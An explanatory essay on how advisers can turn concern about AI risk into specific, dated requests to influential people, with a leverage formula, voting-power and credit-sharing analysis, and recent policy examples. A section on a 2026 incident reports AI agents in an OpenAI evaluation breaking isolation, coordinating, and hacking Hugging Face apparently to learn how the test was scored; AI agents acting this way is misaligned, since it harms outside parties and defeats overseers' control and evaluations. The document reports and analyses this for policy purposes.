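# Finding high-leverage actions that influential people can take on AI risk

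## What is being asked, and of whom

High-leverage actions on AI risk are specific things an influential person can do to make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely, and that achieve much for the effort and resources they take. People who brief politicians and executives are familiar with the need for such actions. A senator, chief executive or newspaper editor hears the case that advanced AI is dangerous, is convinced, and asks what to do, but often nobody in the room has a good answer.

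*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses some 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held with congressional staff in May and June 2023, while working with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. He had expected people to dismiss talk of extinction as science fiction, but few did. Many asked whether he had draft legislation, meaning a short text written like a bill. He had none, and was working on a response to a government consultation that grew to more than 20 pages. Others were worried but had no plan to act, and told him they were glad someone else was thinking about it. Only about one office in ten was considering a bill of its own or a leading part in someone else's. Akash warns that staff are polite to visitors, so their warmth proves little, but politeness does not explain why so many asked about draft legislation.

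Legislators can seldom work out alone what to do about AI risk, so whoever convinces them that it matters also has to bring the request. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes briefings that García Martínez gave in the UK for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. A member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and hardly any office had someone free to study AI.

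### Who counts as influential

An influential individual is a person whose office, ownership, expertise or audience lets them change decisions that most people cannot.

Office means a post with formal powers. Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, can create and chair a Cabinet committee on AI, and put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He has promised to do both, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

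Ownership gives more control than a senior job over what a company builds and where money goes. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field) was arriving and that the industry would probably have to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry most of the votes at Meta, so he would decide if the two men disagreed about the path.

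Experts can influence people in office. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that the race to build self-improving AI could kill everyone. Within days, unnamed people close to negotiations between three US senators said his resignation had largely motivated a bipartisan safety bill, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Anonymous accounts of why politicians act deserve some caution, and several alarming cyberattacks by AI agents that summer may also have motivated the bill. Still, few researchers have been credited with that much influence on legislation, even by anonymous sources.

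People with an audience can have a similar, indirect influence. García Martínez takes press articles to her meetings with lawmakers, who more often than not ask to keep them. One article on her list is a *New York Times* column by Kevin Roose, who has no vote in any British parliament and whose readers are mostly on another continent.

Many people draw on more than one of these sources of influence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a post, a founder's stake, a scientific reputation and a large audience. The source of a person's influence limits what one can sensibly ask of them. Burnham and Zuckerberg can make different decisions themselves. A useful request to Coxon or Roose has to take account of who listens to them, because they can only influence what somebody else decides.

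The group is small. The head of the French think tank CeSIA guesses in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that about 100 people set the direction of AI policy worldwide, surrounded by about 1,000 staff, ministerial advisers, think-tank researchers and leading journalists. Nobody has counted them, and his figures leave out most of the owners.

### The risks

Loss of control is the risk that an AI system pursues a goal its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. The system need not be conscious or malicious. Engineers train a modern AI model on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they have only a limited understanding of what it has learned. Such a model could correctly conclude that doing what its developer wants is not the best way to achieve whatever goal it has acquired. The UK's AI Security Institute,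 a government body that tests advanced models, believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

A person with bad intentions can use a capable AI system to cause harm even if the system does only what it is told. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* named the two forms of misuse that most worried governments in February 2025: help with chemical and biological weapons, and help with cyberattacks. In November 2026, a cyberattack that Burnham described as "enabled using AI tools" forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, though the authorities had not established who was behind it.

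The third danger is concentration of power. Rulers and owners have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Whoever controls AI systems that do this work would need far fewer of them. A milder version of the danger is concentration of knowledge. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called at the United Nations in September 2026 for public capacity to audit AI models instead of dependence on "a handful of private actors".

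Those private actors are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as saying that the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Each company therefore has reason to fear that pausing alone would give a rival the lead.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, could make all of these dangers arrive faster. People and AI systems now share the work of proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments, and training and testing models. As AI systems take over more of these steps, each generation can arrive sooner and, because it is better at research than the last, speed up the next. In the full form, no human takes part. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, suggests that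 an "intelligence explosion" of this kind might take between 3 and 12 months, and would prefer to spread it over ten years. His range is a conjecture, since nobody has observed the full process. The worry does not depend on the exact figure, because laws, inspections and treaties take years, and people who no longer do the research lose their most natural opportunity to notice that something has gone wrong.

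### The Hugging Face incident

Part of this happened in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation on a large number of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026).

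In August, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

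The agents were in a hacking exercise and appear to have been trying to understand it better, so their behavior should not be read as a wish for power. The disturbing part is that a leading developer's barriers failed, an outside company suffered the damage, and the developer took a week after the attack ended to learn that its own systems were probably responsible. These failures give an influential person reason to care about supervision inside AI companies, even without a theory of superintelligence.

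### The case that the risk is overstated

Some well-informed people remain unpersuaded. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, calls large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, Alliancy, 2026). If he is right, the worst scenarios involve machines that nobody yet knows how to build, and rules written now may regulate the wrong thing. The head of CeSIA, who disagrees with him, lists LeCun and many economists among the reasons governments have not acted.

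President Trump objects to the remedy. He rejects international control of AI outright, and he told the UN that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in".

Another doubt is about motive, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. In a letter quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Darren Jones, a former UK minister, called for a treaty but acknowledged the charge of "marketing hype" before share sales. The charge fits executives better than it fits Coxon, who resigned, or Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to speak about the danger. But sincere people can be mistaken, so sincerity does not settle the disagreement with LeCun. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 per cent. Both numbers are personal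 judgements. Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent could still favour precautions that cost little, but reject expensive ones that Hubinger would accept.

### How the question took shape

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a list of eleven research questions about AI. He was arguing against his colleagues' common belief that the field had enough thinkers and lacked only money, power or connections in government and AI companies. He thought fewer than 20 people worked full-time on such questions. Until they made progress, he expected to see few "tangible, well-targeted ways" to use money or political influence. He still favoured building up both in the meantime.

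His appendix explains why the missing answers matter to anyone with influence. One question is how hard it will be to align AI systems, so that they reliably do what their makers intend. If it is very hard, the best use of influence is to persuade people of the danger and get companies and countries to slow down together. If it is fairly easy, it may be better to help the most careful developers or countries build advanced AI first. Two advisers who disagree about this could ask the same senator for opposite things. Karnofsky also asks how fast the transition will be. A fast one favours working directly on the habits of the few companies and governments in the lead, while a slow one leaves time to improve institutions in general.

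The appendix has less on policy. Immigration rules, subsidies for chip factories and export controls appear only as things that might affect which country develops the technology first. Karnofsky's closest example to the convinced senator is an imagined head of an AI company, who is almost sure that three more months of work would produce an automated scientist, and who would need at least another year to make it safe. Karnofsky asks whether this person should go ahead, approach rival companies, or turn to the government, and in that case "what exactly should you be asking of whom?" He knew of no plausible general proposal for what a company in that position should do. None of his eleven questions is about what a particular minister, owner or editor should do this year.

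AI risk drew public attention before there were clear answers about what to do. By mid-2023 the G7 was discussing AI regulation, and the American president and British prime minister were about to discuss extinction risk. *Practical steps to take now that AI risk is mainstream*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, called it "extremely unclear" where the discussion would lead and raised the possibility that governments would make matters worse.

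The head of CeSIA now disputes Karnofsky's diagnosis. He thinks that enough good ideas already exist and that the main shortage is political will. For example, DNA synthesis screening, which would make companies check orders for dangerous genetic sequences, has had advocates for years but is still not mandatory in the United States. SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices, gives its top mark of 35 per cent to Anthropic, but a company that copied every good practice already in use in the industry would score 59 per cent. He also says that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums did not know that serious people see a large problem with AI. Because his organisation does advocacy, he tells readers to discount his view.

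His evidence about neglected measures is strong, but it does not answer the senator's question. The staff Akash met were asking which clause to put into which bill, and a legislator cannot work that out from a list of good practices for companies.

By December 2026 that gap has become a larger share of what is missing, because concern has spread widely among people who hold power. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 sitting members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, a number that had doubled roughly every five and a half months. That is 7 per cent of Congress, so political will is still scarce there. It is less scarce elsewhere. The heads of AI companies asked the UN for controls in September, Burnham has called for international guardrails, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published new appeals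 for limits on 30 November. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the speeches at the UN on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and added that the situation "requires practical solutions".

The available answers often leave the question for someone else to answer. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* answers "what can we do about it?" by proposing to elect a president who shares the concern. That gives voters something to do, but the new president would still have to work out what to do in January 2029. Burnham already holds office, and in December The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* looked for answers in commentators' columns. One commentator, Robert Booth of *The Guardian*, expected him to present Britain as a broker between larger powers. The most specific proposal was that Britain should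 work on openly downloadable models and build far more data centres, which might improve its negotiating position but would not in itself make any AI system safer.

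## How a concrete action differs from concern

To count as a concrete action, a proposal must name the person who will act and state what they will do, which of their powers allows it, the deadline, and what visible sign would show that they did it.

"Take AI risk seriously" answers none of them. A campaigner lobbying British MPs after the Hugging Face incident could instead ask the chair of the House of Commons committee that scrutinises technology policy to question the head of an AI company in public. OpenAI was slow to trace the attack to its own agents, so the chair could ask how quickly that company would notice a similar attack by its own. Commons committees can summon witnesses, but they have little power over people abroad. Mark Zuckerberg turned down a Commons committee in 2018 and suffered little worse than bad publicity. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind from London and would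 find it harder to refuse. The committee decides together whether to summon him, but the chair can propose it.

With a date and a visible sign that it was done, the request becomes: "By the end of February 2027, propose that your committee summon Demis Hassabis to a public hearing on how quickly Google DeepMind would detect an attack by its own agents, and publish what the committee decides." The chair can say yes or no, and anyone can check in March whether it happened. Asking "by what power?" changed the request most, because it ruled out inviting a witness who could stay away and asking the chair for a summons that the chair has no authority to issue.

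A proposal can pass all five tests and still be worthless, because the tests only establish that there is something definite to evaluate. In September 2026 Trump announced that US government documents would start using "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections*. Anyone can check whether the documents use the new term, but the change doesn't make any AI system safer.

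### From belief to a binding rule

Going from a private belief to a binding rule involves concern, then a public statement, a commitment and an act, and people get stuck at every stage.

Someone can believe that AI will be extremely powerful and still not want to restrain it. Trump, for example, sees its power as a reason to stay in the lead. Xinhua reported that he called the technology "super intelligence" in the same UN speech in which he rejected international control of it.

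People who are worried about AI may not say so in public. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that self-improving AI could wipe everyone out and that the process might start in as little as three years. Soares adds that members of Congress had privately praised his forthcoming book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but would not yet endorse it publicly.

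A public statement doesn't have to commit the speaker to anything. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 leaders who endorsed it, including the German chancellor and the Canadian prime minister, but not the leaders of the United States, China, Britain or France. The signatories called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set and verify standards, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's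 *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Many of the signatories could have promised to introduce a testing law at home, but the appeal contains no such promise.

Commitments can also be too loose to lead to action. On 9 November Macron brought governments and companies together for a remote meeting, where seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a common text. They committed to disclosing known risks and providing ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The text does well on some of the five tests, since the companies are named and have full power over their own models, and a planned public directory of evaluation results would give outsiders something to examine. But the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Without a deadline,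 nobody will be able to tell whether a company that has done nothing by next summer has broken its commitment or is just slow to act on it.

Governments that propose a rule may still not get one. Before UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations on rules for machines that kill without human control. The talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified and that works by consensus, so any one of those countries can veto a decision. The seven got an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year". Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that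 rapid progress towards global rules may become feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore.

People don't have to take these steps in order. A company can obey a safety law without anyone there being worried, and a minister can sign an order without giving a speech about extinction. The steps are useful for finding out where a particular person has stopped, as with the official at Soares's dinner, who did not need another briefing on superintelligence.

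### How much gets lost between intention and behaviour

Psychologists have measured how far people's actions fall short of their intentions, at least among ordinary people. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments. In each, researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment or a control group, succeeded in strengthening the treatment group's intention to do something, such as exercise, and then recorded what people did.

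Webb and Sheeran found that the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.36. The average treated person scored higher than about 75 per cent of the control group on intention, but only about 64 per cent on behaviour. With no effect, both figures would be 50 per cent. Intentions affected behaviour less when people had little control over it.

One easy remedy is an if-then plan, in which a person decides in advance what they will do if a certain situation arises, such as "If it is seven o'clock on Monday, I will go for a run." *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) found that, across 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants, making such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. Many of the tests were small, and small published studies tend to exaggerate effects.

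A larger workplace trial found a smaller benefit. Katherine Milkman and colleagues wrote to more than 3,000 employees of an American company about free flu vaccinations (*Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, 2011). In the control group, 33.1 per cent got vaccinated. A prompt to write down a date raised the rate by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. A prompt to write down both a date and a time raised it by 4.2 points.

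A jogger decides alone whether to run, but a minister who wants to regulate an industry needs colleagues, money and often a vote. Webb and Sheeran found that intentions mattered less when people had this kind of limited control, so the gap between intention and behaviour is probably wider for office-holders. If-then plans may also help them less, because such plans work largely by helping people notice a moment they would otherwise have missed, and a minister has staff to do that. A minister who breaks a dated public promise also faces consequences that a volunteer in an experiment does not. The effect sizes therefore should not be applied to officials, and field experiments on officials themselves are better evidence on whether requests work. Still, it would be surprising if ministers acted on good intentions more reliably than joggers do. Tying a request to an occasion, such as the committee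 stage of a particular bill, lets the official's staff schedule it.

### Two public appeals

Advocates have made both vague appeals and appeals with specific dates. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

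In September 2025, CeSIA and another non-profit, The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. Red lines are internationally agreed bans on uses or behaviours of AI too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The organisers' examples include bans on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons and on building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation.

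| Test | *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Nobody named | Governments in general |
| What they do | Treat extinction risk as a priority | Agree on red lines, with the choice of lines left to later talks |
| By what power | None given | Treaties and national laws |
| By when | No date | End of 2026 |
| Visible sign | None | An agreement in operation, with robust enforcement |

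The 2023 sentence was deliberately vague. The Center for AI Safety wanted to make the fear easier to voice by showing how many experts shared it, and by that standard the sentence did well. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September, and three years later she endorsed the leaders' appeal. But nobody can show that the sentence led to her endorsement, or tell whether governments have done what it called for.

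Governments have not yet done what the Red Lines signatories asked. By mid-2026 the organisers reported six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty, but there was no agreement. They had also described two less ambitious outcomes for the end of the year: a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers launching talks on a treaty. In their September appeal, the leaders only urged UN members to explore an institution, which falls short of both.

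Three days after that appeal, the organisers, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, repeated their deadline in *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). By then, more than 27 heads of state and government had signed the leaders' text. With only fourteen weeks left, the organisers were still asking all governments to open negotiations "now" on international thresholds and an authority able to verify them. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has since set a later date. On 24 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The organisers' list of possible red lines also includes weapons that kill without meaningful human control, an issue the Geneva talks have put off until 2028. The organisers' deadline will almost certainly pass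 without an agreement.

American opposition might have defeated any wording, but addressing the request to all governments did not help, because it made no particular government responsible for starting. The organisers count 11 former heads of state and ministers among the signatories, but former presidents cannot sign treaties. Some signatories do hold relevant power, such as Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, but the text contains no request for him to act in that job. The date was still useful because it lets supporters see that they have failed and change their request, for instance by asking one willing government to circulate a draft treaty by a set day.

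### When speaking is the act

For some people, speaking is the most useful thing they can do. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, and he called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Türk cannot pass a law or fine a company, but his office gives him a platform. Stubb and Støre lead countries that can propose a treaty, so when they call for better control of AI, they are using a much smaller part of their power.

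A speech can pass the five tests. For example, a member of Congress who has praised Soares's book in private could enter that praise in the *Congressional Record*, the official account of debates, before the next vote on an AI bill. That request has a speaker, a text, a power, a date and a public trace. Unlike private praise, the speech would also show other worried members that they would not be alone in speaking up. This effect probably shrinks as more members speak, because fewer colleagues are left to reassure. Most celebrities have no legislative vote or colleagues in office, so the effect of their statements depends on what their audience does next.

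### Whether persuasion should come first

Some advocates would spend all their effort persuading powerful people to worry about AI, rather than asking them for a specific action. They argue that few powerful people are worried now, and that those who become worried will find good things to do by themselves because they know their own powers better than a campaigner does.

Few members of the US Congress are worried about AI risk yet, so persuasion is the right approach there. But the heads of government who signed the September appeal are already worried.

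Influential people who are convinced of the risk do know more about procedure than most campaigners. A Senate aide can tell which committee a bill must get through and whose support it needs. But the aide seldom knows which measure would make AI safer, and even governments overlook powers they already have. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, made this last complaint about the leaders' appeal, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said a global agreement takes years to negotiate, while the EU and the US government could enforce existing European law and existing laws against computer attacks today, and hold developers liable. He expects the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, would quickly end irresponsible conduct. That is optimistic, but the appeal von der Leyen endorsed does concentrate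 on new standards and a possible new institution, although her Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models.

The weakest part of the argument is the belief that people who are convinced will find good actions unaided. The leaders who signed in September had ministries to advise them, but they mostly produced a list of things for others to do. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, told a conference that week that people needed to stop "admiring the problem" and start acting, El Cronista reported. Burnham did come up with actions of his own, though so far they are a committee and an agenda item. An adviser can make the case for concern and request a specific action in the same meeting, so a lack of concern is no reason to arrive without a request.

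Soares raises the harder objection that a small request can undo the persuasion. His example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to say plainly that AI could cause extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. They chose a milder bill, which he describes as more or less requiring annual safety reports, though it also required developers to be able to shut their models down. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put America behind China, and JD Vance, who said that it would protect established companies from competitors. Soares thinks neither man had understood that the subject was extinction, and that the drafters were partly to blame. He says the request looked "fishy" because people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports.

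One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, drew the opposite lesson, that the bill might have become law if it had been slightly weaker. Soares's newer evidence is the response to his blunt book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for comments. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is striking for such a book, but most elected officials declined to comment, and praising a book is much easier than voting for a bill.

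A commenter under the essay gave the best reply, asking whose mind a stronger bill would have changed. It would not have won over the AI companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 and probably persuaded Newsom. Soares answered that, as far as he could remember, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate. California's next attempt supports the drafter, since in 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

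Another objection in the same discussion is that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent cannot honestly say only "this should stop", because some ways of stopping could make matters much worse. The commenter compared people who do so to the Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's rule without thinking enough about what might replace it.

An adviser can be candid about the danger and still make a modest request, without implying that the danger is small, if they explain how the two fit together. Soares would tell a senator his full view and then offer to cooperate "in areas where our interests overlap". An adviser could tell the committee chair that superintelligence might kill everyone, that a hearing will not prevent it, and that a hearing would at least establish how slowly companies notice when their agents break out.

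Many documents that describe how AI might cause human extinction end by telling readers to post online and talk to their friends. Readers have complained that this advice does not fit the warning, and that nobody with a senior job will leave it to tweet. The usual defence is that any serious plan needs a public that understands the danger, and that every reader can post today. That is a fair answer for a general audience, but a committee chair can summon witnesses, and one who only writes a post leaves that power unused.

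## What makes an action high-leverage

A committee chair who accepts the case for acting on AI risk may have a dozen actions to choose from and time for only two or three. One way to compare them is by leverage. An action's leverage is its expected reduction in risk minus its expected harm, all divided by what the person gives up to take it.

Asking the most powerful person to act is not always the highest-leverage action. President Trump has more power over American AI companies than anyone else in government, but asking him to accept international control of AI would achieve almost nothing, because he has already rejected it at the UN. A minister in a small country might be a better person to ask. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report*, written for donors who want to protect future generations, says that some small countries have outsized influence as role models and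 "policy exporters". Their policy circles are small, so newcomers can become influential quickly, and mistakes there do less damage. Founders Pledge also accepts that the possible gains in a powerful country may outweigh these advantages. For AI, much depends on whether other countries copy the small one, because a Norwegian testing law would protect few people if no country with a frontier developer adopted something similar.

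Fame is also a poor guide to leverage. A singer with 100 million followers reaches far more people than a Senate aide, but the aide may get to choose the wording of a clause in a bill. An action can also have a large total effect but low leverage if it uses up most of what the person has, as when a minister resigns in protest, which they can do only once.

### The estimate

Two short formulas make the comparison explicit:

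V = p × s × d − h

L = V / c

V is the value of making a request and L is its leverage. The other letters stand for five estimates:

- p is the added chance that the person acts because someone asked.
- s is the chance that the act changes the decision it aims at.
- d is the fall in the probability of catastrophe if that decision changes.
- h is the expected harm, in the same units as d.
- c is the cost to the person, in time, money, goodwill or reputation.

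The word "added" matters in the definition of p. Andy Burnham has already promised to chair a Cabinet committee on AI, so asking him to do it has a p close to zero, however useful the committee turns out to be. Likewise, s is close to zero if a measure would pass anyway, because one more supporter does not change the decision.

Suppose an adviser is about to meet a senator and wants Congress to require AI companies to report serious incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The adviser could ask her to give a speech supporting the rule, or to attach the rule to a must-pass bill, which Congress would find very hard to reject, such as the annual defence bill. All the numbers below are invented. One unit of effort might be a day of the senator's time.

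| | Speech | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| s | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| d | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| h | 0 | 0 |
| V, in chances per million | 1.2 | 30 |
| c | 1 | 10 |
| L, in chances per million per unit of cost | 1.2 | 3 |

The senator is four times as likely to agree to the speech, but the amendment is a hundred times as likely to change the law if the senator agrees. The amendment therefore has 25 times the value, but it costs ten times as much, so it has only 2.5 times the leverage. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a 30-in-a-million chance of preventing it amounts to 240,000 expected deaths avoided.

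Small changes to the guesses reverse the ranking by leverage. If the speech has a 1 per cent chance of changing the law instead of 0.2 per cent, its leverage rises to 6 in a million, twice that of the amendment. The ranking also reverses if the amendment has an expected harm of 20 in a million, perhaps because companies might respond to a clumsy rule by looking less hard for incidents. The amendment's value then falls from 30 in a million to 10, and its leverage falls from 3 in a million to 1, slightly below the speech's. In both cases the amendment still has the higher value.

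### When to use value and when to use leverage

When someone has limited time or goodwill and can put whatever is left over into something equally good, leverage is the right measure. Value is the right measure instead if choosing one action rules out the others, or if the person has plenty of time and goodwill for any of them.

A senator with ten units to spend could give ten of the more effective speeches, with an s of 0.01, or push one amendment. If every speech worked as well as the first, the ten would be worth 60 in a million, against 30 for the amendment. But the tenth speech on incident reporting will probably reach the same colleagues as the ninth. If only the first has any effect, the ten speeches are worth 6 in a million, and she should choose the amendment despite its lower leverage. With eleven units, she should give one speech and push the amendment.

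Dividing an action's value by the money or effort it takes makes most sense when benefits grow steadily with effort. Effective altruist charities, which try to do the most good per dollar, often reason this way. Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that in many contexts benefits don't grow steadily. Legislation is a good example, since doing half the work on an amendment usually produces no law.

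An adviser who has one meeting and can make only one request should normally choose the request with the highest value. Part of the reason p is low for the amendment is that it would place such a heavy burden on the senator, so dividing by c as well counts some of that burden twice.

The senator's own calculation is different because she doesn't have to guess whether she will say yes. With p set to 1 for both options, the amendment has 100 times the value of the original speech and 10 times the leverage. It still has twice the leverage of the more effective speech. An adviser who ranks options by leverage should therefore show her both, because otherwise the adviser could request a speech when she would have preferred the amendment.

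### Pivotal people and veto points

For a vote, s depends on whether the voter is pivotal, meaning that their vote decides the result given how the others vote. On a five-person board that decides by majority, a member is pivotal when the other four split two against two. Those four can vote in 16 combinations, 6 of which are even splits, so the member's Banzhaf measure of voting power is 37.5 per cent. The measure is named after John Banzhaf, although Lionel Penrose had devised it in 1946.

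The Banzhaf measure treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each colleague tossed a coin, but real colleagues have opinions. If each of the other four has a 90 per cent chance of voting yes, independently of the rest, the chance of an even split drops to just under 5 per cent. Individual votes matter less in larger bodies, but one of 101 coin-tossing members would still be pivotal about 8 per cent of the time. Party discipline makes coin-tossing a poor model of the US Senate, where a few moderates may be pivotal repeatedly while most of their colleagues almost never are.

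A member with a veto is pivotal more often than the other members. Suppose the five-person board still needs a majority but can pass nothing without its chair. The chair is now pivotal whenever at least two of the others vote yes, which happens in 11 of the 16 combinations. Each ordinary member is pivotal in only 3, because the chair and exactly one other member must vote yes. Committee chairs in the US Congress have this kind of power because they can usually kill a bill by never scheduling it.

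A veto is much more useful for stopping things than for starting them. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, every country had a veto, so persuading one opponent to agree would have produced an agreement only if all the others had agreed too. An adviser therefore needs to know both the rules and what the other participants will do.

Some vetoes can also be bypassed. A majority of the House of Representatives can sign a petition to force a bill out of committee. California's legislature could have overridden Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 with two-thirds of each house, but did not. The harder a veto is to bypass, the closer the veto-holder's s comes to 1 when they want to block something that would otherwise pass.

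### Dividing the credit

A person's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. When several people are each necessary, adding up their counterfactual effects overstates what they achieved together. Suppose the senator drafts the incident-reporting rule, the committee chair lets it into the bill and the president signs it. If any one of them had not acted, there would be no law. Each person's counterfactual effect is therefore the whole 0.001 reduction in risk, and the three effects add up to 0.003, three times the actual reduction.

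The total can also be too low. If two senators introduce the same amendment and either would have been enough, taking one away changes nothing, so neither gets any credit even though the amendment passed.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives examples in which counterfactual reasoning seems to go wrong like this, and recommends a method named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Each person's credit is the average amount by which the result improves when they join, taken over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. Three people who are all necessary can join in six orders, and the law passes only when the last one joins. Each person is last in two of those orders, so each gets a third of the credit. The two senators with the same amendment get half each. EA Forum's *Shapley values* explains that the shares always add up to the total, and that people who contribute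 the same amount get the same credit.

The method also handles unequal roles. Suppose all five members of the board with the veto-holding chair vote for a measure. Counterfactual reasoning gives the chair all the credit and the others none, because the measure would still have passed if any one of them had not voted. But the chair needed at least two of them. Shapley's method gives the chair 60 per cent of the credit, because the chair is decisive when joining third, fourth or fifth, and gives the others 10 per cent each.

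But credit is a bad basis for deciding what to do next. If a colleague is certain to introduce an amendment, a senator who introduces an identical one achieves nothing, though she would get half the credit under Shapley's method. This is why s in the formula is counterfactual. Shapley values are more useful when several people are deciding together. Three donors who each believe that they alone are responsible for a benefit worth $1 million might together spend almost $3 million on it. Similarly, an adviser who lobbies the senator, the chair and the president should count the benefit of the law once and weigh it against what all three give up to pass it.

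### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 after concluding that he was "not consistently candid" with it (OpenAI, 2023). At the time, the board had as much formal power over a frontier developer as any group is likely to have. The announcement described OpenAI's non-profit parent as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The independent directors owned no shares in the company, and investors had no vote.

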